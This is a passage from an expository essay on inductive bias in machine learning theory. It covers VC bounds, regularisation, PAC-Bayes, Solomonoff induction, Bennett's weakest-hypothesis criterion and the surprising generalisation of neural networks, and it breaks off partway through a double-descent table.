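Without realisability, there may be no hypothesis that fits the training examples perfectly, so the learner picks the one with the lowest training error. That hypothesis may have done well only by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, but that person's next toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

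The remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that, given enough examples, the training errors of all hypotheses in the class are probably close to their true errors at the same time, whatever the distribution. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough. That comes to about 1,280 decisions for the conjunctions, compared with 250 before. Baxter (2011) explains in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* that such bounds grow as 1/ε², and as 1/ε only if the learner can always reach a training error of zero. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

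Counting hypotheses doesn't help if the class is infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe someone who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and each hypothesis is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. There are infinitely many lines, but they are not very flexible. They can divide three points that are not in a row in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points can be divided in every possible way. For instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

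The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, it is 3. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that, for problems with two labels, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension can be very different from the number of adjustable parameters. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

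In the version that Baxter uses, every hypothesis in a class of VC dimension d satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(32/m)(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))]

where e is about 2.718. For the mangoes, with δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.33 after 10,000 mangoes and falls to 0.1 only after about 133,000. Nobody needs to eat that many to learn to choose one. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that people who design learning algorithms do not use such bounds directly. The bounds also fail to explain why large neural networks often predict well after fitting their training data perfectly.

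### Why a small class may be the wrong one

Suppose the best possible line misjudges 20% of mangoes and the learner's line misjudges 23%. The 20% is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of class, and the other 3 percentage points are the estimation error, which comes from limited data. A larger class usually has a lower approximation error and a higher estimation error. Uniform convergence limits only the estimation error, because the approximation error depends on how well any straight line can classify mangoes.

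Ebtekar and colleagues extend their point about the two classes of 361 functions to every class with two labels. Reversing the answer of every hypothesis wherever a fixed yes-or-no function f is "yes" produces a new class with the same VC dimension, however irregular f is, because the reversal turns each set of labellings into another set of the same size.

In the bank example, f could be a table of a million coin tosses. There are still 3.5 billion scrambled conjunctions, and 250 decisions are still enough if the clerk's rule is one of them. But if the clerk uses an ordinary conjunction, each scrambled rule will agree with the clerk on only about half of all possible applications, and almost certainly none will fit all 250 decisions. The bank would at least notice the poor fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues count it as a benefit of uniform convergence that a bad class probably produces a high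 training error. However, the bank would not learn which of the many other small classes to try.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also stress that the classical argument for small hypothesis classes does not assume a simple world, so it remains valid for people who doubt that the world is simple.

### Penalising some hypotheses

A kiosk charges 2 euros for one pencil and two pens, and we want to know what a pencil costs. If w1 is the price of a pencil and w2 the price of a pen, then w1 + 2w2 = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed a method for such problems, now called Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty for large solutions. Here it minimises

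(w1 + 2w2 − 2)² + λ(w1² + w2²)

For every positive λ there is exactly one solution, w1 = 2/(5 + λ) and w2 = 4/(5 + λ). As λ shrinks towards zero, the prices approach 0.40 for a pencil and 0.80 for a pen. Of all the pairs of prices that match the bill exactly, this pair has the smallest squared norm, w1² + w2². We can check this by substituting w1 = 2 − 2w2 into the squared norm, which gives 5w2² − 8w2 + 4 and is lowest at w2 = 0.8.

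Another common penalty uses the absolute norm, |w1| + |w2|. The exact solution with the smallest absolute norm is (0, 1), where the sum is 1, compared with 1.2 at (0.4, 0.8). Both solutions match the bill exactly, but for a single pencil, the input (1, 0), the solution (0.4, 0.8) predicts a price of 40 cents and (0, 1) predicts that the pencil is free. The absolute norm tends to set some weights to exactly zero. This helps when most inputs are irrelevant, as in a search for the few genes that affect a disease, but it is a strange assumption for a kiosk, where a zero weight means that an item is free.

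Here the penalty makes the solution unique, which a restriction may fail to do. According to *Support Vector Machines with Applications*, a solution exists if the class is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the expected loss is continuous, and the solution is unique if the class is also convex, meaning that any blend of two members is a member. With limited data, these conditions do not always ensure uniqueness. Prices between 0 and 2 euros form a compact and convex class, yet a whole line of them matches the bill. The squared penalty leaves only one solution because the midpoint between two different solutions always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties.

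Penalties also make predictions more stable, but they move them away from the best fit to the data. In the example of the taxi trips of 4 and 4.1 kilometres, suppose we add 0.005 times the square of the rate per kilometre to the squared error. The 10-cent rounding then changes the prediction for 10 kilometres by about 3 euros instead of 6. But the prediction from the unrounded fares is now 17.05 euros, while the straight line through them gives 23.

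*Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2005) connects this kind of stability to learning. It proves a probabilistic bound for squared error with Tikhonov's penalty, which implies that the method is consistent, meaning that its predictions approach the best possible ones as the data grow. A related result, which does not depend on Tikhonov's penalty, is that a learner's expected generalisation gap is small if removing any one training example hardly changes its loss on any case. Stability of this sort does not make a learner good, since a program that refuses every loan, whatever the data, is also perfectly stable.

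The user must choose the penalty, including the point from which it measures distance. Someone who remembers last year's prices as 1.50 for a pencil and 0.50 for a pen could penalise distance from those prices instead of distance from zero. The closest exact solution is then 1.40 for a pencil and 0.30 for a pen. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the standard complexity bound for linear predictors depends on how widely the allowed weights spread around some centre, but not on where that centre is. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer small weights to weights near last year's prices.

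Vapnik's structural risk minimisation derives its penalty from uniform convergence. The user orders n hypothesis classes, usually from small to large, and the learner picks the hypothesis that minimises training error plus a penalty. The penalty is the margin of error that the theory guarantees for the first class containing the hypothesis. Each guarantee uses a failure probability of δ/n, so they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

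Suppose the bank ranks conjunctions by their maximum number of requirements, from 1 to 20. The best rule with two requirements gets 8% of 1,000 past decisions wrong, and the best with six gets 7% wrong. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 8.2 and 10.4 percentage points. Adding these to the error rates gives 16.2% and 17.4%, so the bank picks the shorter rule. If the error rates are the same on 10,000 decisions, the totals are 10.6% and 10.3%, and the bank picks the longer rule, because more data shrink the margins and justify a more complicated rule. But the bank chose the order of the classes, and it could have put the scrambled conjunctions first.

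### Weighting hypotheses

Dividing δ equally among the classes gives them equal weight. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, allow any weights. The learner must fix a prior distribution π over hypotheses without looking at the training data. After seeing the data, it chooses a second distribution, ρ, and makes predictions using hypotheses drawn from ρ. Despite the name, ρ need not come from Bayes' rule.

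One version, by Olivier Catoni, applies to losses between 0 and 1 and to a positive number β chosen in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

average true loss ≤ average training loss + β/(8m) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/β

The averages are over hypotheses drawn from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ‖π), measures how far ρ has moved from the prior π. If the learner settles on one hypothesis h, the divergence equals ln(1/π(h)), so the bound is tight for hypotheses that had high prior weight.

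Minimum description length methods favour hypotheses that give a short description of the data, counting the length of the hypothesis itself. They fit into the same formula. We write each hypothesis in binary, using a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a hypothesis of L bits the weight 2^(−L). The divergence for a single hypothesis is then L ln 2, or about 0.69L. With 1,000 examples, β = 400 and δ = 0.05, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 9 percentage points for a 20-bit rule and at most 40 points for a 200-bit rule.

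These bounds hold even if the prior describes the world poorly, although they are then weak. That is an advantage over ordinary Bayesian prediction, where a bad prior can produce confident mistakes without warning. However, the user still has to supply the prior or the code, and a code can assign a two-bit codeword to a table of coin tosses and a long one to "employed, and no earlier default". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that reversibly transforming all the hypotheses, along with π and ρ, leaves the divergence unchanged. A short description therefore gives a good guarantee in any code, but the guarantee does not identify which code will give short descriptions to the rules that work.

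### Learning the bias from related tasks

Baxter asked whether a learner could find a suitable hypothesis class for itself. In his model, the learner faces many related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters. Correcting for small rotations of the image helps with all of them, so the learner could discover this correction on some characters and use it on others.

In Baxter's model, each task is a probability distribution over examples, and tasks are drawn from an environment, which is a distribution Q over tasks. The learner receives m examples of each of n tasks, together with a family of hypothesis classes. For each class, it finds the lowest training error that any of the class's hypotheses achieves on each task, then averages these errors over the tasks. It chooses the class with the lowest average. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough and the family is not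 too rich, the chosen class will probably contain good hypotheses for new tasks from Q.

In one application, all tasks share a neural network that turns the raw input into k features, and each task combines those features in its own way. If the shared network has W weights and there are n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to k + W/n. With k = 10 and W = 10,000, and leaving out constants, a single task needs about 10,010 examples, but each of 100 tasks needs only 110, and each of 1,000 tasks only 20. Once the features are learned, a new task needs about 10. However, the number of tasks needed to learn features that are reliable for new tasks also grows in proportion to W. Baxter and Peter Bartlett tested a similar idea on Japanese characters. They trained a measure of distance between images on 400 characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

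The guarantee applies to the average error over tasks, so some tasks may still have a high error. If the best hypothesis in the class for each task has an error of 2% on average, up to a fifth of tasks could have a best error of 10% or more. The guarantee also requires that new tasks come from the same Q, so it doesn't cover predicting share prices after training on handwriting tasks.

Baxter's theorem is consistent with the earlier result that past problems give no information about the next one when all functions count equally. A Q that picks every function with equal probability satisfies his assumption, and the theorem still holds, but the learner finds that every class small enough to be useful has a high error. Assuming a single Q makes past tasks representative of future ones, but success also requires that the family contain a class that suits Q. Baxter calls the choice of family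 the learner's "hyper-bias", and the user has to supply it. He argues that a family is often much easier to choose than a class, since the user need only suppose that some useful set of features exists and provide a network flexible enough to represent it. That seems right for handwriting, where people had good reason to expect shared features, but the user must still choose a bias, in the form of a family instead of a class.

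### The loss as a given

Baxter lists the loss among the ingredients of a learning problem, along with the inputs, the outputs and the hypothesis class, and the other methods also assume that it is given. Changing the loss can change the answer even when everything else is fixed. Suppose five taxi trips over the same route cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 euros. If we must predict a single fare, the mean, 14 euros, minimises squared error, and the median, 10 euros, minimises absolute error. The mean suits a visitor who is budgeting for many trips, and the median suits one who wants to know what a typical trip costs. More fares would make either estimate more accurate, but they would not show which one the visitor needs. In the example of the grandmother's photograph, nobody has said what makes one choice better than another, so there is no loss to put into the formulas.

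## Priors over all computer programs

The methods of learning theory require the user to supply a hypothesis class, a penalty or a prior. In 1964 the American AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every problem. It covers all computer programs that could have produced the data and gives the shorter ones more weight. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea mathematically rigorous around 1970, and it is now called Solomonoff induction.

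### Mixing predictors

The data arrive one bit at a time, and before each bit a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. This setting is broad because we can write any record in bits, including a list of taxi fares. The usual loss is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor assigned to the bit that arrived. A predictor that assigns 50% to each value loses 1 bit whichever arrives. One that assigns 99% to a value loses 0.014 bits if that value arrives and 6.6 bits if it doesn't. The total loss of a predictor ν on a sequence x is −log₂ ν(x), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that ν assigned to the successive bits of x.

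Suppose we have a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to at most 1. Their mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

To predict with it, we average the forecasts by weight, and after each bit we raise the weights of the predictors that expected it, as Bayes' rule prescribes. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

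loss of ξ − loss of νᵢ ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the mixture's regret against νᵢ. The bound holds for every sequence, however it was generated, and does not grow with the sequence's length. With 1,000 equally weighted predictors, for example, the mixture's regret against the best of them is never more than 10 bits.

### Random programs

Solomonoff's mixture, M, covers every program. It uses a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if its program begins with a suitable interpreter. The machine reads its program bit by bit and prints output that it cannot erase. If we choose each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x.

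The probability of drawing a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs whose output begins with x, excluding those that only add unnecessary bits to another such program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. M is also a mixture of the kind described above, in which a predictor whose code takes L bits has weight 2^(−L).

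The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Short programs are so scarce that fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. M therefore gives much more probability to a string with a pattern than to a typical string of the same length.

Against a predictor whose code takes 1,000 bits, M has a total regret of at most about 1,000 bits. Over a million symbols, that is a strong guarantee of about 0.001 bits per symbol. Over the first 1,000 symbols, the same bound guarantees nothing useful, because it allows an extra loss of one bit per symbol, which is as much as someone loses by saying 50% every time.

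If the data come from a random process that some program can simulate, M's probabilities also converge to those of the process with probability 1. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that this condition is still an assumption about the world, because nature may not be computable. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption because it compares M only with other predictors.

### Putnam's adversary

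No program can compute M, because no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without printing anything will ever print again. We can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in turn, as in McCarthy's blind search, and adding each program's weight once its output begins with x. The estimate never falls, but we never know how much further it will rise. Predictions are harder to estimate because each is a ratio of two rising estimates, so it may go up or down. These ratios eventually settle, but we can never be sure that the next one will be closer.

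A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no cleverer construction would help. Given any predictor that a program can compute, we can build a sequence by repeatedly adding the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (0 if there is a tie). The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives more than 50% to the bit that arrives, so it loses at least a million bits over the first million symbols, while a predictor written for this sequence loses none.

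The adversarial sequence may look ordinary. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives the example of a predictor that always assigns a probability of 50%, for which Putnam's recipe produces an endless row of zeros. We could mix in a second predictor that predicts the zeros, but the mixture would be a new computable predictor with its own adversarial sequence.

A predictor that keeps up with every computable predictor therefore cannot be computable. Sterkenburg uses this to question the sense in which M is the best possible method. If only computable methods count as possible, M is not a possible method. If we also count methods whose predictions programs can only approximate in the same way as M's, a version of Putnam's argument applies to that larger group, and M is no longer the best in it. In practice, anyone approximating M must also decide when to stop calculating and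 predict. If a program can make that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which an adversary can defeat.

### Short in which language?

In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Solomonoff's prior therefore seems to solve Goodman's puzzle in favour of "green". Neth objects that which program is shorter depends on the language, and that on a "gruesome" universal machine the second program is shorter.

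Such a machine is easy to build from an ordinary one. If the first bit of the program is 0, the new machine prints ten zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine. The new machine is also universal, and each old program needs only one extra bit to run on it. Suppose the ordinary machine gives ten zeros a probability of 0.1, and then gives an eleventh zero a probability close to 1. The new machine gives ten zeros a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from the program that switches to ones. After ten zeros, it therefore gives a 1 a probability of about 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

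If a zero arrives instead, prediction with the new machine loses about 3.5 bits at that step. It had gained about 2.5 bits over the first ten zeros, so it ends up one bit behind the ordinary machine. From then on the two make identical predictions, so the gap stays at one bit. But someone could build in a switch after ten million zeros instead of ten, so there is no time by which all universal machines agree.

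The invariance theorem generalises this result. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the Kolmogorov complexities they assign to a string differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That length does not depend on the string, but it can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) therefore describes the error bounds as finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence.

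A preference for short descriptions also excludes very little. As Ebtekar and colleagues explain, we can turn any prior ν into such a preference by giving each sequence x a codeword of about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits, so that whichever sequences ν assigns high probability have short codewords.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the problem of choosing a machine by arguing that the priors of different machines almost surely converge as the data grow. They answer the computability problem by arguing that programs can approximate M, for example by stopping any calculation that takes too long. Neth argues that these answers do not work together. By Putnam's argument, a computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed to converge. They may even move towards complete disagreement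 while seeing the same evidence. Requiring approximations to exclude the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does shortness do any work?

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs, but their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a weight above 0.001, and nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. This does not determine which short programs to favour, or by how much.

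Sterkenburg doubts that shortness explains why the method succeeds. We could generate the random programs by flipping a coin that lands on 0 nine times out of ten. A program's weight would then depend on how many 1s it contains as well as on its length. But biased coins lead to the same family of priors as fair ones, with the same long-run guarantees, which require only that every predictor in the mixture has positive weight.

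A similar dispute concerns PAC learning. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a theorem that textbooks often cite in support of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Its core is the counting bound we used for the bank's loan decisions. There are few short hypotheses, so a short one that fits a lot of data is probably accurate. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, read the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" in favour of complex hypotheses. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a note on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's website, gives an example. Suppose we number all programs and allow only those whose numbers are primes no larger than the sample size. Most of the allowed programs are long, but the bound still holds because few programs are allowed.

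Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms, and that no "anti-Occam" algorithm is possible once these are included. However, they defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as evidence that simple hypotheses tend to be true. Herrmann seems right that the algorithms don't provide such evidence, since the bank's scrambled conjunctions had the same guarantee as the ordinary ones.

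### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They propose measuring accessibility instead, meaning how short the directions to a piece of information can be, given all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For example, we could pass on the text of *Hamlet* by sending the whole play, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if the recipient owns a copy.

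In their model, the universal machine reads this information from a second input, an oracle q. We can think of q as a snapshot of the World Wide Web and of the learner's own disks. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q prints something that begins with x. A short program can fetch a programming language or a large dataset from q. The user no longer has to pick one language, because q contains all the languages the learner knows.

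Let p be the code of a rival predictor μ_p, which may be infinitely long. For every p, every q and every sequence x, the regret theorem states that

loss of M^q − loss of μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

where c depends only on the universal machine. MI^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data. It is defined as

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

where M^(p,q) has both p and q in its oracle. In words, it is the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on x if it could also read the rival's code.

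The proof starts from the definition of log loss, which makes the regret log₂ [μ_p(x)/M^q(x)]. A machine with p in its oracle can run p using an instruction of fixed length, and a random program begins with that instruction with a fixed probability. Adding q to the oracle makes little difference, because a program can ignore it. M^(p,q)(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). Replacing μ_p(x) with M^(p,q)(x) in the expression for the regret gives the mutual information, and the fixed fraction accounts for the constant c.

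Suppose the data are a million tosses of a fair coin, and the rival's code contains a copy of the first 1,000. The universal predictor loses about a million bits and the rival about 999,000. The mutual information between the code and the data is about 1,000 bits, which accounts for the difference. If the code instead contains 1,000 tosses of some other coin, the code is just as long, but the mutual information is close to zero and the rival has no advantage. The older bound, which depends on the length of the code, allows a regret of 1,000 bits in both cases.

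A second theorem applies when an engineer uses q to write a predictor, following a procedure that may include random steps. If the procedure takes r bits to describe, the expected mutual information between the predictor and the data is at most r bits plus a constant. The engineer could still be lucky, but the chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million. So ingenuity cannot produce a much better predictor than M^q without new information.

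### Whether the vantage point justifies the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. They build on a similar argument by Schurz, but he compares his method only with a given list of alternatives, while they compare M^q with everything that a short program can construct from the learner's information.

Asking what a learner has at hand is better than asking what is simple in itself, because the first question has a factual answer. An engineer can copy files to an AI system but cannot decide what has happened in the world so far. But much of the bias has moved into the vantage point without becoming any better justified. Ebtekar and colleagues note that we could build any finite q into another universal machine, and M^q would then be ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine.

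The rest of the bias comes from the choice of universal machine. One suggestion is that people agree on a machine that keeps the constants small, after which the exact choice should matter little. That is true of the total loss, but not of each prediction. In the example of the ten zeros, the ordinary machine and the gruesome one differ by one bit in total. Yet under the ordinary machine the next bit is almost certainly a 0, while under the gruesome one it has a 91% probability of being a 1. A bound with an unspecified constant of a few bits allows both predictions. So Goodman's question about the next emerald remains open, as Neth says it does for Solomonoff induction in general.

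Even the division between vantage point and data affects the predictions. Suppose the learner has seen a long run of zeros. If the zeros are earlier data in the same sequence, the probability of a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, but if they are in the oracle and a new sequence begins, that probability never falls below some fixed positive level. The choice between the two depends on the user's goal. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first approach minimises the total loss over a lifetime, while the second limits the regret in each new episode.

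The theorem also depends on the log loss, which rewards a cautious probability. It does not hold as stated if the learner must answer 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes. Putnam's recipe applied to M^q then produces a sequence on which every answer is wrong, while one of the two constant answers, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. No computable process could produce this sequence, so it may never arise.

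The theory offers much less for real learners, which have limited time. One approximation runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a 2^(−n) share of the computing time. It can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast, but matching a predictor with a 40-bit code slows it down by a factor of about a trillion, and matching one with a 1,000-bit code by about 10^301. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data to others, but they think general-purpose AI systems should aim for their regret bound when the systems have far more computing power than the predictors they compete with.

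Sterkenburg considers such advice almost empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The approximation also loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He recommends studying an actual learner's bias instead, which for neural networks is largely a matter of experiment. M^q can still be useful as a benchmark. If even an ideal learner with the same information would make a mistake, a better algorithm will not prevent it, and the engineers need to supply more information.

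### Preferring the weakest hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett rejects length as a criterion for choosing hypotheses. He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior and whose performance depends on the choice of universal machine. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), he proposed choosing the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. He describes this rule as both computable and objective.

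Suppose a doorman has let in the mayor, who is over 18 and has a ticket, but turned away an adult baker without a ticket and a 16-year-old pupil with one. The rules "admit the mayor" and "admit adults with tickets" both fit these decisions. The first is shorter because it mentions one fact instead of two, but the second is weaker because it covers many more people.

Bennett's definitions make this exact. A vocabulary is a finite set of facts that can be true or false. Here it could contain 20 occupations, "over 18", "under 18", "ticket" and "no ticket", with one occupation per person. A statement is any set of facts that can be true together, and its extension is the set of all statements that include it. A statement's weakness is the size of its extension. "Over 18, ticket" has a weakness of 21, because we can leave it as it is or add any of the 20 occupations. "Mayor" has a weakness of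 9, because there are three options for age (over, under or not mentioned) and three for the ticket.

A task consists of a set of situations S, a set of correct decisions D, and the models that fit them. A decision is a statement that includes one of the situations. In chess, the situation could be a position, and the correct decisions could be the continuations in which the player wins. A statement h is a model if, among the decisions available in S, it allows exactly the correct ones:

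Z_S ∩ Z_h = D

where Z stands for the extension. In the doorman's case, the situations are the descriptions of the three people, and the only correct decision is the description of the mayor. The learner sees a small task and has to choose a model that also fits a larger "parent" task, which has more situations and may have more correct decisions.

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that if all tasks are equally probable, the weakest model, meaning the one with the largest extension, is the most likely to generalise. Let N be the number of statements that are not decisions in the known situations. Any subset of them might be correct in the parent task, which gives 2^N possibilities. If a model's extension contains n of these statements, 2^n of the possibilities lie entirely within it. Bennett takes 2^(n−N) as the probability that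 the model generalises, which is highest for the weakest model. He concludes that no other criterion does at least as well on every task and better on some.

This conclusion is surprising, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no criterion should outperform the others when all tasks count equally. The explanation seems to be that the proof does not use the definition of a model, which must allow exactly the correct decisions. The proof counts every set of correct decisions within the extension, even if the model would also allow wrong ones. Suppose the next visitor is an adult baker with a ticket. Letting the baker in is correct in one task and wrong in another, and by assumption the two tasks are equally probable. "Adults with tickets" fits the first and "the mayor" fits the second, so they tie. In general, for any set of situations, each statement allows exactly one set of decisions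 and so is a model of exactly one task. Under this definition, every model of the small task generalises to the same number of parent tasks.

Bennett's count would be correct if a model only had to allow all the correct decisions, but then the best hypothesis would be the one that allows everything. He notes that, without any information, his formula favours the empty statement.

The experiments do not depend on the proof. Bennett used 8-bit strings in which the first four bits encode a sum or a multiplication and the last four give the result, so each operation has 16 correct strings. In each trial, the program was given some of the 16, built two models that fit them, the weakest and the shortest, and used each to fill in a missing bit in all 16. The table gives the share of trials in which each model got all 16 right.

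| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Each figure comes from 75 to 256 trials. For addition, the difference is well within the margin of error with six strings but far outside it with 14. Weakness was clearly the better guide on these tasks. But Bennett tested only two operations, with 16 cases each, and measured length in a simple logical notation. The results therefore do not show how weakness would compare with program length in a richer language, where the rule for addition is short.

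Bennett acknowledges that his result depends on how he formalises tasks, that other criteria can do better on particular combinations of tasks, and that finding the weakest model takes a great deal of computation. He also accepts that the vocabulary determines which tasks can exist, and suggests that the Apperception Engine, a rule-learning program from DeepMind, generalises well partly because its designers fitted its language to its problems.

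The vocabulary also affects which model is the weakest, much as the choice of machine affects which program is the shortest. If the doorman's vocabulary lists five occupations instead of 20, the weakness of "over 18, ticket" falls from 21 to 6. "Mayor" still has a weakness of 9, so it is now the weakest rule as well as the shortest.

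## The inductive bias of neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss. Stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples per step. Training requires no explicit prior over functions. Large networks can fit almost any data, so VC bounds give no reason to expect them to predict well.

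### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, demonstrated the problem with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained several networks on 50,000 labelled photographs, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer. The researchers had expected training to fail or slow down a lot, because the labels no longer had any relation to the photographs.

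| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

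A VC bound depends on the hypothesis class and the number of examples, but not on the labels. The same bound therefore applies to the runs with random and true labels, and it must be at least 90 percentage points, the generalisation gap in the random-label run. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner confined to a small class would have had a high training error on the random labels, so we cannot get a smaller bound by assuming that training reaches only a small part of the class.

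Explicit penalties do not explain why these networks generalise either. The figures in the table come from training without any. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped the photographs, the test accuracy of the small Inception network rose only from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, such measures together raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, which is a large gain, but even 59.8% is about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing.

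### Benign interpolation

A model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly. Interpolation is called benign if the model still predicts well despite fitting some wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted all the labels, both true and random, and the test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised instead of jumping to chance level.

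A taxi example shows how this is possible. Suppose a visitor has recorded 50 fares, and one driver overcharged by 5 euros on a trip of 7.3 kilometres. A function that follows the true tariff except for a narrow spike at 7.3 kilometres fits all 50 fares and is wrong only for trips of almost exactly that length. Peter Bartlett and colleagues, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, found a similar structure in some linear models and simplified neural networks, where the learned function is the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noise.

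Bounds on the generalisation gap are of little use here. If 10% of labels are unpredictable errors, even the best rule gets 10% of new labels wrong. An interpolating model has zero training error and a true error of at least 10%, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it is trained on.

Neural networks are not the only models that do this. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

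loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γ^j wⱼ²

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j, and γ is greater than 1. The model uses high powers only when low ones cannot fit the data. With this penalty, a polynomial of degree 150 gave a reasonable curve for structured data, but it could also fit pure noise exactly. In another test on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 predicted at least as well as a quadratic and the same polynomial without the penalty, whatever the number of examples.

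### Double descent

In many experiments, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows, peaking near the size at which the model can only just fit the training data. The traditional advice to choose a medium-sized model assumes instead that small models underfit and large ones overfit. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the pattern, called "double descent", widely known in 2019, but Wilson traces it back to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

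The two taxi trips of 4 and 4.1 kilometres are enough to produce it. The true tariff is 3 euros plus 2 per kilometre, but the second driver rounded the fare up, so the recorded fares are 11 and 11.30 euros. We want to predict the true fare for 10 kilometres, 23 euros. When several solutions fit the data exactly, we choose the one with the smallest squared norm, as in the kiosk example.

| Parameters | What the model contains | Prediction | Error |
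|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rate per kilometre | 27.53 | 4.53 |
| 2 | A rate and a fixed sum | 29.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | The same, plus a surcharge on the second trip only | 26.53 | 3.53 |
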